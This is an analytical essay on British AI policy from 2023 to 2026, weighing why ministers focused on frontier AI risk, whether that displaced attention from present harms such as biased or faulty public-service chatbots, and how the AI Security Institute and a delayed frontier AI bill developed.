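The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought that three mostly independent streams flow through government. In the problem stream, events or new data convince officials that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, and the ones that survive tend to be practical and affordable. In the politics stream, elections, new leaders and shifts in public mood affect what politicians want. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens and government may act quickly.

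ChatGPT changed the problem stream by letting politicians try AI for themselves. Ritchie and colleagues trace British concern about AI catastrophe back to around 2012, and by 2014 both the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had written or spoken about the danger. But most politicians had no experience of the technology. When Phillips warned a group of MPs in 2021 that someone could build their own politics into an AI model, one asked him, "What's AI?" By the spring of 2023, MPs could open a chatbot on their phones.

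Policy specialists had already developed most of what ministers needed: the case for treating AI as an extreme risk, the idea of a summit (though on a different subject) and early tests for dangerous abilities. Nobody had a finished plan, but Sunak's advisers could build one from these.

In the politics stream, Britain had a prime minister who liked technology and had limited time before an election. Rishi Sunak had studied at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley, and had to go to the polls by January 2025. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government suggested that Sunak might have seen AI as "his best chance at a lasting legacy" and a distraction from problems at home (Gill, 2023). This could explain why he called a summit before settling how Britain would regulate AI. But Gill also thought people should take Sunak at his word that the subject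 mattered, since a summit was unlikely to win many votes.

National ambition also drew ministers to frontier risk. At the White House in June, Sunak described Britain and the United States as "the world's foremost democratic AI powers", according to ITPro Today. This overstated Britain's position, because Google had owned DeepMind since 2014 and Britain had no comparable model of its own. Dunn argues that this left Sunak with little choice but to bring other countries together for talks. Brexit had also given ministers a reason to look for an alternative to EU rules.

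Sunak faced little organised resistance inside government. Dunn describes a "tense" contest for money and staff among DSIT, the Office for AI, the Government Digital Service and several other bodies, none of which had clear authority over AI. A small group around the prime minister could therefore take control of AI policy more easily than it could have in an area such as tax.

Kingdon's model explains why similar ideas failed in 2018 and 2021 but succeeded in 2023. It also explains why Britain responded differently from other countries. ChatGPT reached France and Germany too, but neither had this combination of a prime minister, advisers and proposals.

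Kingdon also thought that leaders and their closest appointees usually decide which subjects government takes up, while less visible specialists supply the options. Sunak and the people he met likewise put frontier risk on the agenda, and researchers then did much of the work of developing tests and setting up a laboratory.

But policy windows are easy to identify in hindsight, and the model does not explain why ministers took up frontier risk and not social harm. ChatGPT gave people new reasons to worry about misinformation, jobs and bias as well as catastrophe. The Ada Lovelace Institute also had detailed proposals ready, having published them in 2021 for regulating AI.

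### Political convenience

Frontier risk may have won ministers' attention because it was easier to act on. If ministers chose it for convenience, we would expect them to have accepted the cheap and voluntary parts of the proposals and avoided anything that needed a law.

The ministers' laboratory had none of the compulsory powers that Blair and Hague wanted for Sentinel. It began with £100 million that the government had already announced for another purpose, a small sum compared with the £2.5 billion for computing power that Gill mentions among Sunak's other AI plans. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals, by contrast, required new laws and more money for regulators.

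A focus on safety could also help the economy. Clifford claimed in PoliticsHome shortly before the summit that Britain's leadership on safety was "attracting cutting-edge talent and investment from the world's top AI companies". A minister who cared mainly about growth could support the summit for that reason alone.

Still, a summit on discrimination and wrongful decisions would have cost no more. Ministers could have held one at any time after the Lords committee proposed it and ended it with an equally voluntary declaration. Low cost therefore better explains why the government chose a summit and a laboratory than why it focused them on catastrophe.

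Frontier risk may have won ministers' attention because it was a more comfortable subject than present harms. It had no victims yet, so nobody could arrive with a complaint. At a summit on present harms, delegates might have asked about the British government's own use of algorithms to detect benefit fraud, or about its plan to relax the rules on automated decisions. This is a reasonable inference, but no minister or official has said publicly that they thought this way.

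The summit also carried political risk, and Sunak could have found a safer option if he had wanted only an easy win. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, confirmed only a week before it began that she would attend. Many people mocked Sunak's public interview with Musk, which the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called "silly" in an otherwise favourable assessment. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the event a success but doubted that voters would notice.

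### The argument itself

Perhaps ministers changed their minds because they heard a good argument. If so, new evidence or a change in expert opinion should have come shortly before the change in policy, and some of the people who persuaded them should have had no money at stake.

Hinton's opinion carried weight because he had helped to create the technology behind modern AI and was no longer speaking for a company. In 2012 his team at the University of Toronto built the image-recognition system that persuaded researchers around the world to take modern AI methods seriously. He left Google in early May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and over the next three weeks he met Smith, Berry and Burghart.

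Hinton also seems to have given ministers a better argument than the one they had started with. A former official told Dunn that the government had at first worried about chatbots launching nuclear weapons, as in a Terminator film. Hinton thought that was a risk but worried more about persuasion, which would not require a system to have weapons of its own. According to someone who was in the room, he reminded Burghart that Donald Trump had sent thousands of people to the US Capitol in January 2021 "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligent system might get people to do.

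The extinction statement appeared less than two weeks after that meeting, and Sunak later gave it as a reason to act. A prime minister cannot check such claims himself, so when the people who know a technology best say it might kill everyone, it makes sense to pay someone to investigate.

Scientists did not all agree about frontier risk, as officials acknowledged in their paper for the summit, and the evidence of present harms was much stronger. If ministers had followed the evidence, they would have done more about both. One could defend their focus on frontier risk by arguing that a small chance of an enormous disaster matters more than a certain but limited harm, but that is a judgement about priorities, which AI experts have no special authority to make.

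Ministers' later behaviour also suggests that the argument was not enough by itself. AI models were much more capable by the end of 2024 than in May 2023, which should have made the danger seem more urgent. Yet Starmer's cabinet was mainly interested in using AI to save money and increase growth.

### Ranking the explanations

The policy window explanation has the strongest support. Similar warnings and proposals had failed before ChatGPT's release and succeeded soon after it, under a prime minister with personal and political reasons to take them up. But the model is loose, and the other explanations are needed to show who used the window and how.

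Company access ranks second among the explanations. The companies were talking to Sunak and Donelan in the weeks that mattered, and no other group had comparable recorded access to the prime minister on this subject. There is much weaker evidence that the companies used this access to serve their commercial interests.

The argument about frontier risk was the third most important factor, close behind the second. Its effect is hard to separate from that of company access, because executives were among the people making the argument. Hinton's meetings are the main reason to think it would have had some effect without the executives.

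Political convenience ranks fourth among the explanations for why ministers noticed frontier risk, but it is the strongest explanation for why they responded without a law.

Think tank groundwork ranks fifth. It helped provide the staff and some of the ideas, but mostly after Sunak had become interested. Networks and money come last, because The Citizens identified real connections but did not show that they had affected any decision before June 2023. These two rankings are the least certain, since both kinds of influence would have worked mainly through officials and advisers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would deserve much more of the credit if civil servants' diaries from spring 2023 showed that it had been briefing Downing Street on AI before 24 May.

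## Whether attention to frontier risk displaced concern for present harms

In June 2023, the month Sunak announced the summit, the journal Nature ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute made a similar complaint in New Scientist. If they were right, ministers' concern about catastrophe had taken attention away from people like the disabled man whom the benefits office's chatbot misled.

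Critics who call frontier risk a distraction may mean that warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms, take up ministers' time, or divert money and legislation. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, voters might worry a great deal about biased algorithms while their government does nothing about them.

### The argument in steps

Most people who make the distraction argument do so in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, pieced together a fuller version from editorials, blogs and interviews:

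1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the public debate on policy, and argue for regulating themselves.
   - AI companies steer discussion towards future risks.
   - Politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that does not exist yet.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
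3. Therefore talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with those harms.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. They accept that investment rose steeply, but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They point out that executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone worried about AI, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. As for legislation, in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

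They reject the second premise because attention is not always zero-sum, and concern about one danger of a technology can lead people to look for others. But they concede there may be some trade-offs.

This is a useful criticism of the argument in general, but it offers little evidence about Britain, since most of the examples are American. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the British summit emphasised existential risk, but reply that international meetings naturally deal with global problems, much as climate summits discuss warming more than the loss of local habitats. That is a fair defence of the summit's agenda, but it doesn't show what British ministers neglected at home while preparing for it. One of the group, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

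*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of CSER in Cambridge, responded to the Nature editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Individuals clearly can, but it is harder to say whether a small government department can work on both at once.

### What the warnings do to public opinion

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

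Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate risks, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. All headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

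Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be, though not every study included all three questions. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. If such headlines distract people, the figures for immediate harms should be negative.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
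|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
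| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some low p-values by chance, so they adjusted the values to account for this.

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, at least on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on immediate harm were positive, though only one was statistically convincing. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

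The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harm, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. It comes from the second study, the only one with British participants. The third study was larger and found no such fall, so the result was probably chance. But its participants were all American, so the evidence about Britons is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests.

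Even a perfect result would not settle what happens in government. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a minister who spends an afternoon on biological weapons can't spend it on benefit claims. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas ministers heard the same warnings for months from people they admired. Hoes made only a limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

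British surveys are consistent with the experiments. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) reports a survey of more than 4,000 adults in Britain, carried out in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. The two institutes commissioned another in November 2024. NatCen, which ran it, explains in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* that it used a panel recruited by random sampling and asked about specific uses of AI in fields such as policing, healthcare and finance, because people's views vary with the use. Six of the eight uses were the same as in the first survey, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025).

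Between the two surveys, frontier risk went from an obscure subject to the theme of a world summit. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reported that the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% over the same period. The later survey had 3,513 respondents. Two-thirds of them said they had experienced harms such as false information, financial fraud or deepfakes, according to *What does the public really think about AI?* (ITI, 2025), an article for translators. People cannot always tell whether AI was involved, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The surveys cannot show what public opinion would have been without the summit, but people who had lost interest in present harms would probably not have given these answers.

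Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction hardly moves people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has failed to produce lasting public mobilisation. In their Centre for Future Generations summary of the paper, which has the same title, they recommend talking about nearer harms such as lost jobs, which raise more concern. They want to mobilise people, so they have a practical reason to get this right. If they are right, warnings of extinction are too weak to displace people's other worries.

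### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues also rely on indicators that Grunewald compiled in 2023, in one of the first attempts to check the distraction claim against data. The indicators covered new policies, Google searches, the social media followings of people who work on AI ethics, and grants to organisations concerned with present harms. Grunewald also drew a comparison with environmental campaigning.

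None of these showed a collapse in concern for present harms. People searched for "algorithmic bias" more after the spring of 2023 than before it. Searches for the Ada Lovelace Institute rose slightly, while those for the Turing fell slightly. The Ford Foundation, a large American donor, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million in August 2023, more than any earlier grant it had made to the group. Copyright was a possible exception, because greater interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright after controlling for general interest in AI.

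This evidence from 2023 counts against an immediate and general loss of interest in present harms. But ChatGPT was making people more curious about AI in general, so a subject could attract more searches and still get a smaller share of attention. Foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so those made in 2023 may not have reflected a recent change in interest. The model also depended on the assumption that no omitted factor affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. Grunewald, who worked nearer to the frontier-risk side, considered none of the indicators conclusive on its own. The indicators also provide almost no evidence of how British ministers spent their time.

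### Ministers' time

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Ostmann and Birtwistle, investigated the government's priorities more thoroughly than anyone else, hearing 41 witnesses and reading more than 900 pages of written evidence. In *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024, the committee concluded that ministers were concentrating too much on "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety".

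They based this partly on the government's own announcements in 2023, whose focus had moved from building British capability to safety. They also noted that the government had disbanded the AI Council in July and, by September, the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on responsible uses of data and AI. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said that ministers wanted more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. Wendy Hall, whom the Nuffield Foundation had made chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2020, told the committee that government had "pivoted" into a "tunnel of safety and security risks".

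Other witnesses disagreed. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said the government's work was still balanced, although its rhetoric had changed. Ian Hogarth thought the national security problem was urgent enough to come first. Camrose admitted that the government's tone had swung between innovation and risk, and hoped to give the two equal emphasis in future.

The clearest sign of delay was the state of the central teams promised in the white paper. The whole plan depended on these teams, which were supposed to help regulators apply the five principles. In November 2023, eight months after the white paper and in the same month as the summit, officials from Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that they did not know what shape the teams would take. DSIT said the teams had 23 staff, 10 of them evaluating risk. The peers thought the delay "reflects prioritisation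 choices".

That is probably right, though frontier risk may not be the only reason. Roberts and colleagues complained in May 2023, before Sunak announced the summit, that the government had given little detail about these teams. A government that had never settled how to staff them might have been slow anyway.

The committee's verdict also only partly supports the social-harm side. The peers wanted faster action on immediate risks and thought existential risk "exaggerated", but their main complaint was that ministers were neglecting AI's opportunities. They wanted more computing power, more support for university spin-outs, and perhaps a language model under British control. The Tony Blair Institute would have welcomed much of this.

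They did not dismiss frontier risk altogether either. They thought a catastrophe, meaning roughly 1,000 deaths in Britain or more than £10 billion in damage, was unlikely within three years, but worried that nobody had agreed on warning signs. They wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models and called it naive to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies. It is consistent to believe that ministers talked too much about catastrophe and did too little to prevent it.

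Donelan (2024) replied for the government in April that its approach was already balanced, and listed the £3.5 billion it had invested in British AI since 2014. She also described a new team that kept a register of AI risks, covering both catastrophes and familiar problems such as bias. But she said the government had set up risk assessment first, and that formal arrangements for coordinating regulators were among its "next steps". More than a year after the white paper, officials still had not finished these arrangements, which were the part of the plan that mattered most for people with a complaint.

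The committee's chair was only partly satisfied. Stowell (2024) pointed out that a substantial share of the initiatives on Donelan's list dated from before the shift the committee had criticised, so they were not evidence against it. Her example of neglect was copyright, on which ministers had held a series of failed roundtables, while AI safety had a new institute and the prime minister's attention. Donelan answered on 16 May that many of the initiatives had begun in the past year.

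Of the three claims, the one about ministers' time has the most support. Senior people had limited time in 2023, much of it went on the summit and the new institute, and work on regulators fell behind. The lists of ministers' meetings also support the claim, because DSIT's ministers met the leading AI companies one to one far more often than they met the organisations that spoke for people harmed by AI. But there is no record of a minister putting off the regulators' teams to work on frontier risk, so the link between that work and the delay is an inference.

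### What the money shows

AISI received far more new money than regulators did for their work on AI.

| Money | Purpose |
|---|---|
| £100 million for 2023–24 and 2024–25 | The Taskforce and AISI |
| About £400 million by 2030, as planned in late 2023 | AISI, including the £100 million above |
| £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review | AISI |
| £10 million, announced in February 2024 | Preparing regulators for AI and training their staff |
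| £400,000 | The Fairness Innovation Challenge, on reducing bias |

The first two figures and the last come from the committee's inquiry, and the regulators' £10 million comes from Donelan's reply. The 2025 figure comes from Civil Service World's *Spending Review* and may overlap with the earlier plan, so the two should not be added together.

According to the figures for its first two years, AISI had ten times as much money as the regulators' fund. If Britain's roughly 90 regulators had shared the fund's £10 million equally, each would have received about £110,000, enough to employ one or two specialists for a year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination, told the committee that it had no data scientists and no specialists in AI governance.

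These figures are easy to misread, however. AISI's budget for 2023–24 was £35.5 million, of which 86.6% was capital spending:

£35.5m × 0.866 ≈ £30.7m for capital, leaving about £4.8m for salaries and other running costs.

Some of the difference in funding reflects the cost of the work, since testing large models requires expensive equipment and writing guidance for employers does not. Regulators were also paying for AI work out of their ordinary budgets, and the £10 million was on top of that. Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, and the Financial Conduct Authority had more than 75 data scientists.

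AISI spent some of its money on addressing harms that were already happening. From the start, its tests were meant to cover effects on society. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that its work included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyber attacks. It still does work that fits the frontier-risk frame. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that it was studying whether models could escape human control and supporting a project that would distribute up to £27 million for research on keeping AI systems aligned with people's goals.

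More importantly, comparing two budgets can't show what the government would have spent if nobody had worried about frontier risk. The Taskforce's £100 million was never meant for regulators. If the turn to safety took money from anything, it was from the original plans for British foundation models and AI in public services. Without that turn, an equality regulator might have received the same amount or less, because the £10 million came three months after a summit that had made AI a political priority. Demonstrating displacement would require a document showing that officials cut the regulators' share to pay for AISI, or a similar country that ignored frontier risk and spent more on present harms.

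Both sums are also small compared with what ministers spent on making Britain competitive in AI. They committed £1.5 billion to computing in 2023 alone. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI companies and hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is 160 times the regulators' fund. Advocates seeking a share of public AI spending for warehouse workers or benefits claimants would have had more to gain from the growth budget than from AISI's.

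The evidence on legislation is also mixed. By 2024 the government was saying that it might eventually need binding rules for developers of the most powerful systems, while for everyone else it offered guidance and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. Ministers considering new AI law were therefore focused mainly on frontier models, as the distraction argument predicts. But attention to frontier risk did not deprive the disabled man of a new law, because the white paper had already refused new rights to redress in March 2023, before Sunak took up the subject. Parliament also passed a law on present harms in the weeks before that autumn's summit, the Online Safety Act, which dealt with illegal content on social media.

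### Remedies that serve both

If the same remedies would address both frontier risk and present harms, it matters less which one ministers talk about. The best candidates for remedies that address both are testing, incident reporting and liability.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had already made overlapping proposals on testing and incident reporting. The Lords committee likewise asked AISI to look for early signs of catastrophe and to develop ways of finding harms to society.

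Liability may be the most promising of the three, because it would give companies a reason to prevent harm before any regulator got involved. BT's director of data and AI, Zoë Webster, told the committee that companies like hers might have to answer for faults in a model without knowing what data its developer had trained it on. According to Donelan's reply, the government's early work also found that a business using AI could be "on the hook" for risks that arose when someone else built the model, while the developer was hard to hold to account. If the benefits office could recover its costs from the developer, the developer would have a reason to find the fault first and to learn what else its model might do.

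*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose people have stopped believing official information will find it harder to contain a pandemic, whether or not AI had any part in starting the outbreak. On this view, work on present harms can also help prevent catastrophe. The paper is described as a first step and does not estimate the size of the effect, so it gives a minister a reason to look for overlaps between the two kinds of work but doesn't help in dividing a budget between them.

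The remedies conflict in several places, probably most sharply over open models, which anyone can download and change. Open models let outside researchers look for bias and help small firms compete with large ones. But Google DeepMind told the Lords that once a model is openly available, people can get round its safeguards and nobody can reverse its spread. DeepMind has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models. A rule that kept dangerous models closed would make it harder for some researchers to check them for discrimination.

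A law that applies only above a certain level of capability will not cover the crude program that sets a warehouse worker's shifts, while a law that applies to every system may leave regulators little time for the few models that could do enormous damage. The two concerns can also require different technical work. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which might reduce discrimination but, on some accounts of existential risk, would be ineffective against it.

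Liability also works less well as the harm gets larger. A developer can pay compensation for a lost benefit, but no company could pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Preventing a pandemic would require checks before release by people who understand advanced models, and the government had few of them in 2024. AISI had recruited 30 technical experts by that April. An expert who is testing models for dangerous knowledge of biology cannot also be helping the equality regulator find out why a chatbot fails disabled claimants.

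## What ministerial attention produced: an institute without a statute

AISI recruited many more experts after April 2024, and by late 2026 it was one of the best-known bodies of its kind in the world. It still could not make a company give it access to a model. Labour had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful AI, but two and a half years later ministers had not introduced a bill.

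### Why a laboratory was quicker than a law

Sunak could set up AISI with an announcement, because it took over the Taskforce's money and staff and needed only the companies' consent to test their models. The companies gave up little by consenting, since they got skilled testers for free and kept control of their releases.

A law would have forced ministers to settle questions that AISI could leave open. They would have had to define a frontier model in terms a court could apply, although their own definition changed whenever a more capable model appeared. They would also have had to decide what developers must do, who would check compliance, and what would happen to an American company that refused. Any of those decisions could have started a dispute with the companies, the US government or another British department.

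AISI probably also made a law seem less urgent, because ministers could now point to the institute when asked what the government was doing about catastrophe. And since AISI depended on the companies' goodwill, ministers had a new reason not to upset them.

### A hundred experts and no right of entry

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By October 2026, AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

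Its budget had also grown. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. That makes AISI's about $80 million, or £60 million at $1.33 to the pound. The £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review would also come to £60 million a year if ministers spread it over four years. In the autumn 2026 Budget, ministers added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much was for AISI.

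AISI's legal position did not change. Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days, and AISI wants a month to test it with the safeguards switched off. The company can offer a week with the safeguards on, or refuse access. If AISI finds a fault it considers serious and the company thinks the fault is minor, the company's opinion prevails. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee complained in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the two sides' safety assessments differ.

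Voluntary access has still produced results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and says ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The paper calls AISI "highly effective", but says its way of working has been under threat because it relies on the companies' goodwill.

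These successes show that testing by consent works when a company wants it, but they cannot show how many dangerous faults AISI missed in models it never saw or saw only briefly.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

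AISI had worked on bias from the beginning, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers had now explicitly excluded it.

Others shared his worry about a narrow remit. Five months earlier, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper organised by the Tony Blair Institute, had cautioned against describing AISI's role "solely in national-security terms". Helen Margetts, the Turing's director of public policy, was one of its six authors. Ben Robinson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Alexander Babuta of the Turing's security centre contributed, although contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

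The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had less to lose from the change than the Ada Lovelace Institute. AISI kept testing for the dangers that worried the centre most, and the present harms it still covered, such as fraud, are crimes with a clear offender. The disabled man who lost his payment was the victim of a badly tested chatbot, and AISI was now less concerned with problems like his.

Kyle did not need Parliament's permission to remove one of AISI's functions, because no law listed them. By July 2026, ministers had moved the work of his department, DSIT, to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. At the end of November, the web page where AISI posted de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still described the institute as part of DSIT.

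### The promised bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes.

In the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

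The government did begin drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute cited press reports that it would make AI companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which a government funds but does not run day to day. Sixteen companies had made the commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to assess the risks of their models, set limits on the risk they would tolerate, explain how they would stay within those limits, and decide what to do if a model exceeded them.

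Ministers delayed the bill at least twice in 2025. In February they reportedly held it back to stay aligned with Donald Trump's new administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. By June Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation until at least 2026.

Each reason was understandable, but the second made the bill much harder to pass. The original plan would have covered only a few companies. Adding copyright brought in musicians, newspapers, film-makers and every developer that wanted to train on their work, and the Lords had just spent months fighting the government over copyright.

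The other half of the manifesto sentence did better. Narayan said in October 2026 that he had been proud to be the minister who banned the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent. Such images have identifiable victims, and almost nobody defends them in public. A minister could also ban them without deciding how dangerous the next generation of models would be.

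Parliament also changed the law on automated decisions, but in the direction the Ada Lovelace Institute had opposed in 2023. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the ban on such decisions, much as the 2023 data bill would have done.

Britain passed several laws affecting AI, but ministers' interest in frontier risk was not the main reason for any of them.

### What the think tanks wanted in it

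The Ada Lovelace Institute made most of its main proposals in 2023, before there was a bill to discuss. The Tony Blair Institute published its joint paper in September 2024, when ministers were expected to act soon. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggested registering developers in its 2023 guide with the Turing's security centre, and proposed emergency powers in 2025, when the bill was already late.

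| Provision | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Tony Blair Institute's joint paper | Ada Lovelace Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | A register of developers, perhaps with licences later | At first, only well-resourced developers of highly capable systems | Developers of all powerful foundation models available in Britain |
| Information | Ministers could demand it in an emergency | Developers would report what their models can and cannot do | Developers would report large training runs, training data and suppliers |
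| Incidents | Companies would have to report serious ones | The bill would cover reporting and monitoring after release | Government would keep a public national record of harms |
| Power to intervene | Ministers could direct companies and restrict access to a model | Ministers could impose penalties until a regulator took over | Regulators could act on developers before a product reached the market |
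| Help for individuals | Outside the purpose of the emergency powers | Left to existing regulators and later laws | An ombudsman and clearer rules on liability |

The three organisations came closest to agreeing about incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted to hear about biased public services as well as catastrophes, and the Tony Blair Institute cited both of the other organisations on the need to watch what happens after a model's release. A minister who wanted a short and fairly uncontroversial bill could have started with incidents.

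They disagreed more about which models to cover. The EU's AI Act used a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations during training, while an American executive order then in force used 10²⁶, ten times as many. Neither number measures danger directly, because someone could train a small model specifically to do harm, and training gets cheaper. Margetts and her co-authors therefore wanted a threshold that combined several measures, including cost, and that experts could update without a new Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute's broader coverage would have avoided part of this problem, but would have given regulators far more companies to supervise.

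The joint paper also shows how far the Tony Blair Institute had moved on AISI. In 2023 Blair and Hague had wanted one laboratory to do research and guide regulation, because they thought the two were inseparable. The joint paper, which the institute co-wrote, argued that AISI "should not become a regulator" because companies would trust it less. It called for Parliament to make AISI independent by law and cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. Ministers had meant to make the Centre independent but never did, which the paper argued had made it less effective.

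Under the joint paper's plan, AISI would report publicly on whether companies were complying, and ministers could use its evidence to impose penalties. A company may be franker with scientists who cannot punish it themselves, but its lawyers would soon notice that what it told AISI could lead to penalties. The plan would therefore have protected AISI's reputation for independence better than companies' willingness to talk.

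The group doubted that Britain could enforce much alone, because fines do little to change the behaviour of very rich companies and stopping a release in Britain would not stop it elsewhere. They still wanted enforcement powers in the bill, partly to prepare for stronger rules. They thought early 2025 would be the ideal time to introduce the bill, after the American election and around an AI summit in Paris. Ministers followed the group's advice not to rush.

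None of these plans would have postponed action on present harms entirely. The joint paper argued that a narrow bill made sense only if existing regulators got much more money and ministers published a timetable for closing the remaining gaps in the law. It compared AISI's planned budget with the regulators' £10 million, a comparison one might have expected from the Ada Lovelace Institute. However, the first bill it proposed would not have helped a claimant misled by a benefits chatbot, who would have had to hope that ministers kept to the timetable.

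The joint paper's listed contributors include people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, but no one from the Ada Lovelace Institute. This may partly explain why the paper has so little about individual complaints. It does not explain why the government's bill was narrow, because ministers had decided that before the group wrote the paper.

### A campaign to ban superintelligence

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had made its case mainly to officials. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, concentrated on Parliament. Its staff briefed MPs and peers individually and asked them to support a public statement calling for binding rules. By the end of 2025 more than 100 had done so, including Des Browne, the former defence secretary who had praised *Future Proof* in 2021. ControlAI's backers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who provides much of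 the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's early donors.

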